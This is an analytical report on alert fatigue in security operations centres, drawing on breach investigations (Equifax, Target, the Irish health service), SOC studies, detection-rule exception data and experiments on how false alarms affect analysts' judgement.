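The evidence is firmer for a ransomware attack that disrupted Irish hospitals in May 2021. The Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health service, commissioned the consulting firm PwC to review the attack. PwC found that the intruder had infected the first workstation on 18 March. On 31 March the workstation's antivirus software detected two tools that intruders commonly use, but it was set to record threats without blocking them, and nobody investigated the detections.

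On 13 May the antivirus supplier emailed the health service's security staff about unhandled threats dating back to 7 May on at least 16 systems. The staff arranged for the servers to be restarted. The ransomware ran early the next morning.

The March detection failed at the third point. The May warning, which came closer to the damage, failed at the fourth, because staff read it but chose a remedy better suited to a faulty server than to an intruder. Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, since the message came from a person at the supplier who had already picked out the alerts that mattered. PwC also found that the health service had no single person in charge of cybersecurity, so it was unclear who should have treated the email as an emergency.

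### What the reports leave out

In all these cases the investigators knew which alert mattered before they began. Bloomberg's journalists wrote, in the passage that Schneier quotes, that Target's alarms should have been "impossible to miss". They were judging a handful of alerts that Target had found by searching its logs after the Justice Department called. At 300 events a day, the Minneapolis SOC would have received about 3,900 between 30 November and 12 December. Five of these, or about one in 780, were FireEye's alerts about the program that sent out the card numbers.

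Whether it was reasonable to dismiss those five alerts depends on how many similar ones Target had received and how many of them were real. If it had received two "malware.binary" alerts in the previous month and both had been real, dismissing five more would be very hard to excuse. If it had received 2,000 and all had been false, most analysts would have expected the next one to be false too. Checking it might still have been worth the effort given the stakes, but the failure would look like alert fatigue rather than carelessness. The public accounts are equally consistent with both histories.

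Investigators could settle such questions by publishing how many alerts of each kind a SOC received and what analysts did with them, but they almost never do. Target gave Congress only a rough figure, "a few hundred". Capita gave the ICO monthly counts, but the public version includes only the percentage increases. There are decent reasons to withhold these numbers, since an attacker could use them to judge how overloaded a SOC is.

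The people who supply the accounts also have their own interests. Target faced angry customers and Congress when it described its team's judgement, and Capita was contesting a proposed £45 million penalty when it first mentioned the automatic stop. The two people who told Bloomberg that Target had switched off automatic deletion had audited FireEye's role in the breach, and that detail favours FireEye. These claims may all be true, but outsiders can check few of them.

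Alerts that staff answer in time also rarely lead to a public report. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive one genuine alert about an intruder, and staff at 990 of them stop the attack. Staff at the other ten ignore the alert, and regulators investigate the large breaches that follow. All ten reports describe an ignored alarm, although staff ignored only 1% of the genuine alerts. If staff at 500 companies had ignored theirs, there would be more reports, but each would read much the same. Counting breach reports therefore cannot show how often staff miss genuine alerts, or whether they miss more of them after many false ones.

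Attacks that raise no alert create the opposite bias. Some are never discovered, so nobody writes a report about them either. Collections of known breaches probably understate failures at the first two points, where a sensor cannot observe the activity or a rule is missing. The Equifax breach, in which monitoring equipment could not read the traffic, is known only because the company eventually noticed it.

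One successful response became public in detail because the same attack hit many other organisations. In May and June 2023, intruders whom investigators linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email that Microsoft hosted for customers, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government had set up to study major incidents, described in its 2024 review how the department's SOC received alerts from a rule its own staff had written to detect unusual mailbox access.

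The activity could have been normal, and the same rule had produced false positives before. The department's staff rated the alert as only moderately serious but investigated it, and they contacted Microsoft on 16 June, a day after first noticing something odd. Microsoft then found that the intrusion had affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

The success was partial because the intruders had already downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. It also depended on a log that Microsoft then supplied only with a more expensive licence. Customers without that licence could not have written the same rule, so for them the failure was at the first point.

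The staff investigated the alert even though the department's rule had produced false positives before. Perhaps it helped that they had written the rule themselves and knew what it was for, or perhaps the earlier false positives were few. The Board's review does not give a count. If the analyst had closed the alert, investigators would probably have found the same false positives alongside several accurate warnings, and many readers would have blamed the breach on alert fatigue. To find out how much false alarms change people's responses, researchers have to study how teams handle alerts on ordinary days, or run experiments in which they control the number of false alarms.

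## Investigations of Equifax: a monitor that could not see

Unlike staff at Target and Capita, staff at the credit bureau Equifax had no alerts to act on. In 2017 intruders spent eleven weeks copying personal records out of its databases. Equifax had tools for detecting this kind of theft, but they could no longer read the traffic because a certificate had expired.

### How traffic inspection works

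When a browser connects to a website, the site's server sends a certificate, a small file with the site's name, an expiry date and a public key, signed by a company that browsers trust. The server keeps the matching private key secret. Once the browser has checked the certificate, the two sides agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything they send. Anyone watching the connection can still see the two addresses, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. A detection rule that looks for a malicious command in a web request therefore cannot find one.

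An organisation can get around this for its own websites by placing an inspection device in front of the server and giving it a copy of the certificate and private key. The device then handles each connection in four steps:

1. It receives the visitor's encrypted request.
2. It decrypts the request.
3. It passes the readable version to the detection tools.
4. It sends the request on to the server, and treats the reply in the same way.

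Equifax had such a device in front of ACIS, the system behind the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. The device decrypted traffic for an intrusion detection system, which raises alerts, and an intrusion prevention system, which can also block traffic. When it stopped decrypting, Equifax lost the use of both tools.

It isn't obvious why an expired certificate should have this effect, since the private key still works after the expiry date. *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, a question on Stack Exchange, raises this puzzle. The device may have checked the date and stopped working. Alternatively, someone may have given the web server a new certificate and key without copying them to the device, so the device's old key no longer matched. The second explanation seems plausible, because the portal's visitors would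 have seen browser warnings if the server itself had used an expired certificate for more than a year.

A device that cannot inspect a connection can either stop it or let it through. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for SSL/TLS Inspection Proxy*, a standard for evaluating a related kind of device, calls these options "block" and "bypass". Bypass has ordinary uses, such as keeping employees' connections to their banks private. According to the congressional report on the breach, as quoted in the Stack Exchange post, the default setting on Equifax's device also allowed bypass when the certificate had expired, so web traffic continued to ACIS. The portal kept working normally, so its users had no reason to complain.

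### Eleven weeks without an alert

The House Oversight Committee (2018) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reconstructed the attack. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) begins with a flaw in Apache Struts, the software the dispute portal ran on. The US government publicised the flaw on 8 March 2017, and Equifax sent the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have fixed the portal never received it. A scan of the network a week later also missed the flaw.

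Unidentified people had already found the weakness on 10 March, but took no data. The main attack began on 13 May. The intruders found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into 48 databases unrelated to the portal. They sent these databases about 9,000 queries and found unencrypted personal data 265 times. They removed the data in small portions over encrypted web connections, so that the transfers looked like normal traffic.

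On 29 July Equifax renewed the certificate, and staff immediately noticed suspicious traffic involving an address in China. Some of the data leaving ACIS may have been image files from consumer credit investigations. Equifax blocked several addresses that day. The next day it saw more suspicious activity and took the portal offline. By then the attack had lasted 76 days by the official count and had exposed the records of at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

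Equifax officials told GAO that an administrator had found the problem during routine checks of the status and configuration of IT systems. If these checks were routine, they had missed the expired certificate for at least most of a year.

### How long the device had been blind

The House Oversight Committee reported that the device had been inactive for 19 months. GAO wrote that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. Part of the difference is that the committee counted up to the renewal in July 2017, while GAO apparently counted up to the start of the attack in May. If so, GAO's figure puts the expiry in July 2016, about twelve and a half months before the renewal.

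Journalists and vendors have interpreted GAO's ten months differently. Fortune (2018) counted back from when staff noticed, which would move the certificate's expiry to September 2016. DigiCert (2024), a company that sells certificates, counted back from when the attackers got in.

Neither reading goes back as far as the House report's date of 31 January 2016, which was fifteen and a half months before the attack and just under 18 months before the renewal. The committee may have arrived at 19 months by counting January 2016 and July 2017 as whole months. The committee's date is still the better evidence, because it comes from documents the committee obtained and refers to the certificate for a named web domain. GAO relied on Equifax's officials and documents, and did not independently verify the company's security controls. The officials might also have been thinking of a different certificate,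 since Equifax had many expired ones.

The certificate on the ACIS device was one of more than 300 expired certificates that the House Oversight Committee counted at Equifax, 79 of which were for monitoring business-critical domains. According to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, cited by Tech Monitor, 67 of the company's web applications could not have generated any intrusion alerts for almost two years.

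No one at Equifax seems to have been clearly responsible for renewing certificates. ITAM Review's *Equifax and cybersecurity* quotes an employee who said the company needed to "define who owns SSL" (an older name for web encryption) and create a process for updating certificates. The committee concluded that if Equifax had had such a process, with defined roles, the certificate would have been valid when the intrusion began.

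Equifax complained that it had not had enough time to review the House report before publication and that it had found "significant inaccuracies" (SiliconANGLE, 2018). The committee's Republican staff wrote the report. Democrats published their own on the same day, but their complaint, in House Oversight Democrats' *Top Dems Release New Staff Report on Equifax Breach* (2018), was that the Republicans had left out Democratic suggestions for preventing future breaches. Neither objection does much to weaken the account of the certificate, because Equifax's own officials had told GAO three months before the report that the certificate had expired before the attack and that the device had not inspected encrypted traffic during it.

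### No alert to ignore

Equifax's analysts never received an alert about the stolen data, so alert fatigue cannot explain why they did not respond. The failure was at the first of the five points, where the sensor cannot detect the attack.

Equifax might have been able to notice the theft without a working device. Encryption hides the content of a connection but not which machines are talking to each other. The security blog Shostack + Friends asks whether the dispute system normally connected to all those other databases, and whether anyone would have detected the extra connections. Equifax also failed to limit how often a system could query a database. The intruders averaged nearly 120 queries a day, and Equifax officials told GAO that the total was far more than normal operations would need. A rule that counted queries could have raised an alert without decrypting anything.

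It is less clear what would have happened if the certificate had been valid on 13 May. The committee thought that Equifax could have seen the suspicious traffic much earlier, "potentially mitigating or preventing the data breach". The speed of the discovery on 29 July supports this, but the circumstances were unusually favourable because an administrator had just repaired the device and was probably watching its output. In May, the first sign of the attack would have been one alert in a queue, and Equifax's staff could have misjudged it, as Target's analysts misjudged theirs. But they would have had eleven weeks of chances to catch the attack, and the prevention system might have blocked some of the traffic automatically.

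To the SOC, a blind monitor looks the same as a monitor with nothing to report. False alarms ordinarily help analysts distinguish the two. Suppose a working monitor produces an average of three false alerts a day from one website, each independent of the others. A day without alerts has a probability of about 5%, so it means little. A week without any has a probability of less than one in a billion, and anyone who noticed it should conclude that the monitor was broken. In practice, alerts come in clusters, which makes quiet spells more common, but a silent year would still be very strange.

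Nobody at Equifax seems to have drawn this conclusion, perhaps because other systems kept producing alerts. A lack of alerts from one website is easy to miss unless someone counts alerts by source.

Making a monitor more precise also weakens this accidental check. If the same monitor raises only one false alert every 60 days on average, there is a 61% chance that it will raise no alerts for a whole month even when it works perfectly. An organisation that eliminates its false alarms therefore needs another way to know that its monitor is working.

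### Checks that would have revealed the fault

The simplest check is an alarm before a certificate expires. If the House report's date is right, a reminder 30 days ahead would have gone out on 1 January 2016, more than 16 months before the intruders arrived. It would have required a list of certificates and a recipient whose job was to act on it. DigiCert's article cites a 2020 guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that recommends a central inventory of certificates. DigiCert has an obvious commercial interest in this advice, but the advice fits what went wrong at Equifax.

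Reminders can themselves cause fatigue. A company with more than 300 expired certificates would have received hundreds of reminders, and staff might have learned to delete them unread. Sending the 79 that concerned critical domains to a named person would have made this less likely. Even then, an expiry alarm would not reveal other kinds of fault, such as a failed disk or a disconnected cable.

An alarm that goes off when the volume of inspected traffic falls below an expected minimum covers more causes of inspection failure. The web server's log shows how many encrypted connections it received in a day, and the inspection device can count how many it decrypted. For the dispute portal, the two counts should have been close. On or about 1 February 2016, the decrypted count would have fallen to zero while the server's count stayed the same, and an alarm could have gone out the next morning.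 Comparing the two counts works better than setting a fixed minimum, which would cause false alarms on public holidays.

Equifax would have had to make this comparison for each application. If 67 applications carried equal amounts of traffic and the device stopped decrypting traffic for one, the total decrypted volume would fall by only 1.5%, well within normal daily variation. The volume of decrypted traffic also does not show whether the detection rules work, because a device can decrypt everything and pass it to a tool that has no rule for the attack.

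Regular test events check more of the path. An engineer writes a rule that must raise an alert whenever a chosen phrase appears in a web request. Every day, a program sends the portal a harmless request containing that phrase from outside. If no alert reaches the SOC within, say, ten minutes, something between the website and the analyst's screen has failed. At Equifax, the first test after the device stopped decrypting would have produced no alert, so staff would have learned of the fault within a day.

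A test has to send its traffic the way an intruder would. A test that used an unencrypted request would have passed at Equifax throughout the attack, because the detection tools could still read unencrypted traffic. A monitor meant to catch stolen data also needs a test in which a dummy file leaves the network. Tests can also reveal a rule that deliberately suppresses a detection, if they resemble the activity the rule exempts.

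Daily tests of all 79 critical domains would add 79 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, these would take nearly 20 hours to handle, so software should match each test with its expected alert and notify a person only when an alert is missing. The software should recognise tests by a code that changes every day, because an intruder who learned a permanent code could use it to disguise an attack as a test.

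### What blocking would cost

If the inspection device had blocked traffic it could not read, the dispute portal would have stopped working as soon as the device stopped decrypting. Consumers would have complained, and because staff can hardly ignore an outage, someone would presumably have renewed the certificate within hours. The device would then have been working when the intruders arrived.

The drawback is that a clerical mistake takes down a service even when nobody is attacking it. Sectigo's *Equifax Data Breach Revealed to Be Due to Unknown Certificate Expiration* mentions an outage at the telecommunications company Ericsson, where an expired certificate cut off service for millions of people. If Equifax had applied the same policy everywhere, its 79 expired monitoring certificates could have caused 79 outages on business-critical domains.

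DigiCert puts the Federal Trade Commission's penalty alone at $575 million. If blocking would certainly have prevented the breach, it would have been worthwhile as long as each of the 79 outages cost less than about $7.3 million. That figure assumes hindsight, because most blind monitors do not lead to a breach this large. If the chance of one were one in ten, the limit would fall to about $730,000 per outage. A few hours without the dispute portal would probably cost less than that, but an outage in a system that lenders use all day might cost more.

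Equifax could have avoided most of these outages with a grace period. The device would send an urgent alarm, let uninspected traffic through for 24 hours, and start blocking it only if nobody had fixed the fault by then. An intruder could still steal data during those 24 hours, which is a small risk if the data leaves in portions over eleven weeks but a serious one if it can all leave in half an hour. For expired certificates, the Stack Exchange user suggested that the device keep decrypting and issue a warning. That would work whenever the old key could still decrypt the traffic, and it would have caused neither an outage nor a loss of visibility.

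## Interviews, surveys and alert records from working security teams

Breach investigations examine cases where security failed. To learn how analysts handle alerts on ordinary days, researchers have interviewed them, worked beside them and, at one SOC, counted the alerts from a four-year period.

### Where "99% false positives" comes from

The figure in the title of *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi and colleagues, comes from a single remark by a lead analyst at a British company that monitors other firms' networks. The analyst added that the team still had to look at the false positives.

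The first of the study's two stages was a survey of 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, but only six respondents agreed that these systems were inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed. The rates of real threats that respondents reported also varied widely. One reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

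The researchers then interviewed practitioners, partly to find out why they complained about false positives but did not condemn the tools. Benign triggers explained much of this. An incident responder at a Bulgarian monitoring company said they made up most alerts, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that they also made up most of the 99%. This is plausible, but the percentage and the explanation came from people at different companies, and neither person gave a count.

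The sample is also biased. A random sample was impractical, so the researchers reached practitioners through senior managers, and at one organisation they interviewed several people together. Staff may be reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they close alerts without reading them.

The interviews are more useful for showing how too many alerts can change analysts' decisions in opposite directions. Some analysts had lost respect for tools that gave no reason for an alert. Analysts at the outsourced firms were afraid of missing something, so they passed many doubtful alarms to the customer. That protects the analyst but leaves the customer to sort through the alarms, and the customer may then learn to ignore the firm's messages. Analysts trusted alerts more when they had written the rules themselves for a particular network.

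### Managers, analysts and burnout

In earlier interviews for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), none of the eight analysts and ten managers considered false positives a major problem, which seems to contradict all this. But five of the 18 were seriously concerned about the volume of unfiltered and unrelated alert data. The two views are compatible if people use "false positive" only for a tool's mistakes, and not for correct alerts that nobody needed.

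The most common complaint, raised by about 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that they could not see the whole network they were defending. One manager at an outsourced SOC said it received alerts from clients' devices that it had never agreed to monitor. Reducing the number of alerts would not give a SOC a view of the whole network.

Managers and analysts disagreed most about three issues: the speed of response and level of automation, how to measure a SOC's performance, and how well the tools worked. On each issue, the share of analysts who saw a problem differed from the share of managers by roughly 30 percentage points or more. The groups were small enough that a gap of that size would close if about three people had answered differently, so the ranking is only suggestive.

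The disagreement about performance matters for explaining ignored alarms. Kokulu and colleagues found that incident counts and average response times were poor measures of success because incidents differ so much in severity. Some SOCs also assess analysts by the number of tickets they close, which gives even a fresh, attentive analyst a reason to dismiss doubtful alerts quickly. An outsider could easily mistake this for alert fatigue, but reducing the number of alerts wouldn't remove the incentive.

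Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say, so researchers trained in anthropological methods took jobs as analysts and kept notes on what they observed. The resulting study, *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, 2015), explained burnout by a cycle of four factors, which a Microsoft blog post lists as skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. Analysts with few skills get little freedom to act and are left with routine tasks. These tasks give them few chances to try anything new, so they learn little and remain unskilled. The researchers checked the model against fieldnotes from a second security operations center, at a higher education institution, and it explained the burnout there too.

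Burnout in this sense is broader than alert fatigue. Hundreds of benign triggers a day would contribute to it, but so would a manager who only lets analysts follow a checklist. Halving the alerts might not help much if the rest were just as monotonous and the analysts still had no authority. The fieldwork therefore supports giving analysts time to improve detection rules, which varies their work and removes some of the noise.

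### What the alerts turned out to be

Yang and colleagues, who reconstructed the 2021 break-in at the Illinois research facility, also counted the facility's network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap in late 2020. There were 115.6 million alerts, or about 87,000 a day, for a SOC of nine people. Their breakdown by cause covers only the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards. By then, the SOC had improved its rules and begun blocking some outside addresses automatically.

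| What the alert was about | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

To identify failed attempts, the researchers took the alerts that had led to an automatic block and removed those with harmless causes. For benign triggers, they reviewed each type of alert with two of the SOC's analysts and counted only cases with clear evidence, so the 48.9% is a minimum.

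These counts support the "99%" only if failed attacks count as false alarms. More than 99.9% of the alerts were false by that definition, but at least 27% were true if failed attacks count as real. The counts better support the claim that benign triggers outnumber the tool's mistakes. The table has no separate row for mistakes, but even if every unknown alert were one, benign triggers would outnumber mistakes two to one.

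Benign triggers are a mixed group, however, and two causes account for nearly three-quarters of them. About 2.7 million came from outside security firms that the facility had hired to test its defences, and 92% of these alerts related to a newly discovered flaw called Log4j. Another 2.55 million were informational notices, mostly that the monitoring tool had failed to write to its log. The logging notices fit the label poorly, since nobody had done anything that looked like an attack, but benign triggers would still outnumber the unknown alerts without them. It is also uncomfortable to see them among alerts that staff can ignore, because Equifax had no such notice when one of its monitors stopped recording. But more than 4,000 arrived each day, too many for staff to treat each one as a warning.

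The frequently cited figure of 0.01% also needs care, because the Illinois break-in set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. The other two successful attacks in the period set off 13 between them. Without the Illinois break-in, the share would have been about one alert in 1.1 million. The figure mostly reflects how heavily a single attacker scanned the internet, so it is a poor estimate for any other organisation.

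Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day. Examining each of these for 15 minutes would take 3,400 hours a day, so nine people must have grouped most of them or left them unexamined. About 57% of the alerts that weren't blocked were benign triggers, and the rest were unexplained.

About 39% of the alerts that led to an automatic block had harmless causes. The SOC could tolerate this because blocking an outside address seldom interrupts anyone's work. The address with the longest record of apparent attacks, active on 573 of the 578 days, belonged to a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking and had not documented.

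The monitoring tool also shortened the queue by merging all its alerts about a scan into one summary, but the summary left out the list of machines scanned. To identify the machines an attacker had probed, the researchers had to search separate connection logs, which the SOC deletes after two years.

### Exceptions that outlast their reasons

A team can add an exception to a detection rule to stop alerts at the source instead of blocking or grouping them. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, published in August 2026, measures what happens to these exceptions over time. Companies rarely show researchers their detection rules, because the rules would reveal what the company cannot detect. The paper therefore uses SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that practitioners from many organisations contribute to and that records every edit.

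The records run from December 2016 to April 2026 and include 4,204 rules. Maintainers changed the detection logic of 2,355 of them at least once, in 8,234 revisions. For each revision, a program counted the rule's exceptions and the conditions that define what it looks for, before and after the change. A revision counted as a suppression if it increased the number of exceptions but not the number of conditions. The second requirement matters because a maintainer may extend a rule to detect a new kind of event and add an exception to limit the alerts from that addition, in which case the rule detects more than before.

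The program also compared the contents of lists within rules. If a rule already exempts three programs by name, adding a fourth leaves the rule's structure unchanged but stops it from flagging one more program. Such additions made up 31% of all suppressions, and earlier methods that compared only the structure of rules would have missed them.

Maintainers added exceptions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended with more and 37 with fewer. The average number of added exceptions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to 0.57 by 2026, so the growth is not just a result of the collection getting larger.

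Maintainers' notes on their edits suggest why. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31% of the notes on suppressions, compared with 3% of those on unrelated revisions.

The paper measures how long exceptions last using survival analysis, a method from medical research that can include cases still running when the data end. An estimated 90% of exceptions were still in place after one year and 87% after three. When maintainers did remove an exception, they did so within six months about half the time and within a year about three-quarters of the time. The paper argues that exceptions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops the alerts that would have prompted someone to reconsider it.

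The paper found no sign that maintainers took more care when a rule was the only one in the collection for a certain attack technique. 63 of the 71 exceptions to such rules were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 exceptions to other rules. But only eight exceptions in the smaller group had been removed, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

One rule in the collection shows how an exception could hide an attack. The rule raises an alert when a program loads a file that Windows software uses to manage shadow copies, the snapshots from which users can restore lost data. Backup programs load this file routinely, and ransomware loads it just before encrypting a victim's data. For its first fifteen months, the rule exempted only individual programs. On 31 October 2022 a maintainer exempted everything in the two "Program Files" folders, where most Windows software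 is installed, and that exception was still there three and a half years later. The rule includes a comment with a request that users replace the folder with the exact programs they know need the exception.

Suppose a company copies the rule and nobody reads the comment. An intruder needs administrator rights to put a file in "Program Files", but intruders often get them, as the one at Capita did about four hours after the first alert. The intruder puts ransomware in a new subfolder and runs it. When the ransomware loads the file, the exception, which was written to spare analysts false alarms, prevents the rule from raising an alert. Another rule might still catch the attack.

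Many exceptions are easier to exploit than this one. For 64% of the 5,336 file or folder names listed in exceptions, an intruder without special rights could exempt a program just by giving it the right name or location. The paper suggests that reviewers start with the 657 entries (12%) that are both broad and this easy to exploit.

These findings do not show that the exceptions are mistakes. An exception for a backup program, for example, should stay as long as the company uses the program. The study did not cover attacks or companies' private rules, and SigmaHQ's maintainers may find it harder than an in-house team to know when the reason for an exception has gone. The counts are also approximate. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 83% of the suppressions the researcher could judge were genuine, which would reduce the 1,642 to about 1,360. Other errors make the count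 too low. If a maintainer replaces two named programs with their whole folder, the list gets shorter and the study's program records a relaxation, though the rule now ignores more. Some apparent removals are only changes of spelling. In the shadow-copy rule, 24 of 27 exceptions were still in force, and maintainers had only rewritten the other three.

### The origin of the popular figures

The often-repeated figure of 17,000 security alerts per organisation each week comes from *The Cost of Malware Containment*, a 2015 Ponemon Institute survey of 630 American IT and security staff. Damballa, which sold tools for finding infected computers, sponsored it. Respondents put the weekly average at 16,937 malware alerts. They considered 19% of these reliable and said their organisations investigated 4%.

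The 4% figure is therefore an estimate by respondents, more than a decade old, about one kind of alert, and a company with a product to sell paid for the survey. It is also easy to misread, because respondents thought most of the alerts they didn't investigate were worthless. More worryingly, they considered about 3,200 alerts a week reliable but investigated only about 700, so they left at least 2,500 reliable alerts uninvestigated. If those estimates were right, lack of time was a bigger problem than distrust of the alerts.

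Other vendors give different numbers. Corelight, which sells network monitoring, puts the average SOC at around 10,000 alerts a day, four times the Ponemon rate. GreyNoise, which sells a service for filtering out false positives, states that an analyst wastes 8.4 hours a week on them. It says it averaged a few existing reports and did no study of its own. Readers who see the average quoted elsewhere may mistake it for a new finding.

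According to Security Magazine, the *2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report* found that 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day. This backlog includes alerts that someone will deal with later, so the figure doesn't show how many are never investigated. In the same survey, 62% said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff leaving.

Recent independent figures on alert volumes are scarce. Ndichu and colleagues' 2026 review of research on alert screening still relies on industry reports for the claims that volumes are high and backlogs are growing. Volumes also vary too widely for an average to mean much. Among the 20 people Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, nine received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day and some received more than 100,000.

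### Why nobody has counted the missed attacks

This evidence makes it fairly certain that many SOCs receive far more alerts than they can examine. It is much harder to find out how many attacks they miss as a result.

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from the SOC's own records whose causes had already been established. They asked the analysts whether each case was a real security problem and why. The analysts gave the right verdict 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence was associated with better explanations.

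An analyst who reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may get the next case wrong. One of the six cases was a scheduled scan by the organisation's own security scanner. An analyst who dismisses it because scans are usually harmless will be right, but will also dismiss an intruder's scan from another machine. The 17% of verdicts that were wrong do not measure how often analysts miss attacks, because four of the cases involved no threat and in the other two a tool had already blocked or quarantined it. The analysts also knew that researchers were testing them, and they did not have thousands of other alerts waiting.

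Yang and colleagues checked 11 successful attacks in the Illinois records against the alert logs. The SOC had discovered seven through its network alerts and learned of the other four, which those alerts had missed, from users or other sources. Analysts therefore did not completely overlook any attack in this sample that the tool had reported, though they were sometimes slow. One of the seven, in which someone with an internal account was mining Bitcoin, set off a single alert on a day with almost 25,000. The SOC had added a rule for this after an earlier mining incident raised no alert. That may have helped the alert stand out, since analysts place much more trust in rules they have written themselves.

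It is encouraging that the analysts caught all seven attacks, but seven is a small sample. If they typically missed a third of such attacks, they would still have about a 6% chance of catching all seven. The larger problem is that the 11 would not include an attack that analysts dismissed and nobody else noticed. Its alerts would be among the 3.4 million that the researchers could not explain.

A SOC could look for such attacks by re-examining old alerts, but checking them at random would be impractical. Rechecking 10,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The two quieter attacks in the later Illinois records raised 13 alerts out of 14.4 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the 13. To measure how often people miss real attacks, researchers need to already know where the attacks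 are, which usually requires an experiment.

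## Experiments on how false alarms change people's judgement

Besides measuring how often people miss real attacks, experiments help to separate three effects that often go by the single name of fatigue:

- People respond to an alarm less often when it is usually wrong.
- People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them.
- People tire during long watches.

Analysts' distrust of security alerts and the rarity of real attacks both result from a queue in which most alerts are false. Distrust affects whether an analyst investigates an alert at all, while rarity affects what the analyst notices during the investigation. Tiredness comes from hours of work and would affect an analyst even if most alerts were real, so it is not alert fatigue in the narrow sense.

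### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists analyse such errors with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell real signals from harmless ones) from their decision threshold (how much evidence they need before acting).

Suppose an analyst gives every alert a suspicion score. Harmless alerts score 50 on average and real attacks 70, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the analyst escalates anything above 60. The table shows what happens if the analyst becomes more reluctant to escalate or worse at recognising attacks.

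| | Average score of attacks | Threshold | Attacks escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 60 | 84% | 16% |
| Higher threshold | 70 | 70 | 50% | 2% |
| Lower sensitivity | 60 | 60 | 50% | 16% |

A higher threshold for escalating alerts and a lower sensitivity to the difference between attacks and harmless alerts both make the analyst miss half the attacks. Only the number of harmless alerts the analyst escalates shows which change has occurred. Distrust is usually thought to raise the threshold. The rarity of attacks seems to raise it too, but some studies also find lower sensitivity. A tired analyst whose attention lapses would lose sensitivity.

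A higher threshold can be reasonable. If one alert in ten is real and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the analyst in the example would do the least harm overall with a threshold of about 71, and would miss 54% of attacks. If missing an attack were nine times as harmful as a needless escalation, the best threshold would be 60 again. An analyst who has adjusted for how rare attacks are, but not for how harmful it is to miss one, will therefore miss too many.

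### Alarms that are usually wrong

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

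Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them catches only a quarter of the real dangers and is right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch every danger. If people matched at the 2% precision in Axelsson's example, they would answer one alert in fifty. The lowest reliability Bliss and colleagues tested was far higher than 2%, but Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) also observed that operators often respond slowly or not at all to warnings that are seldom true.

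Security analysts are in a better position than the students because they can usually check an alert before deciding. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises earlier experiments in which people checked alarms more often when they knew the system was unreliable, which slowed them down. When people had too little information to check an alarm, they tended to respond to every alarm or none.

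### An experiment with intrusion alarms

Layman and Roden then came closest to testing how false alarms affect security analysts. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the university's IT security office and two computer security courses. The volunteers played junior analysts who had to decide whether to escalate each alarm to a senior colleague. Each volunteer received either course credit or an entry in a gift card raffle, regardless of how well they did.

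Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins. The screen showed the cities, the time between logins, the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a VPN, which can make someone appear to be elsewhere. Participants also had a guide to judging the alarms and practised on five of them. The alarms came from a collection that Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, had derived from real ones at the university.

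Each participant judged 50 alarms, plus two that checked whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers excluded one participant who failed a check. In one group half the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The researchers call these percentages false alarm rates, but they are the share of alarms that were false, so they correspond to a tool with a precision of 50% or 14%. Participants weren't told how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

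| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms out of 50 | 25 | 7 |
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

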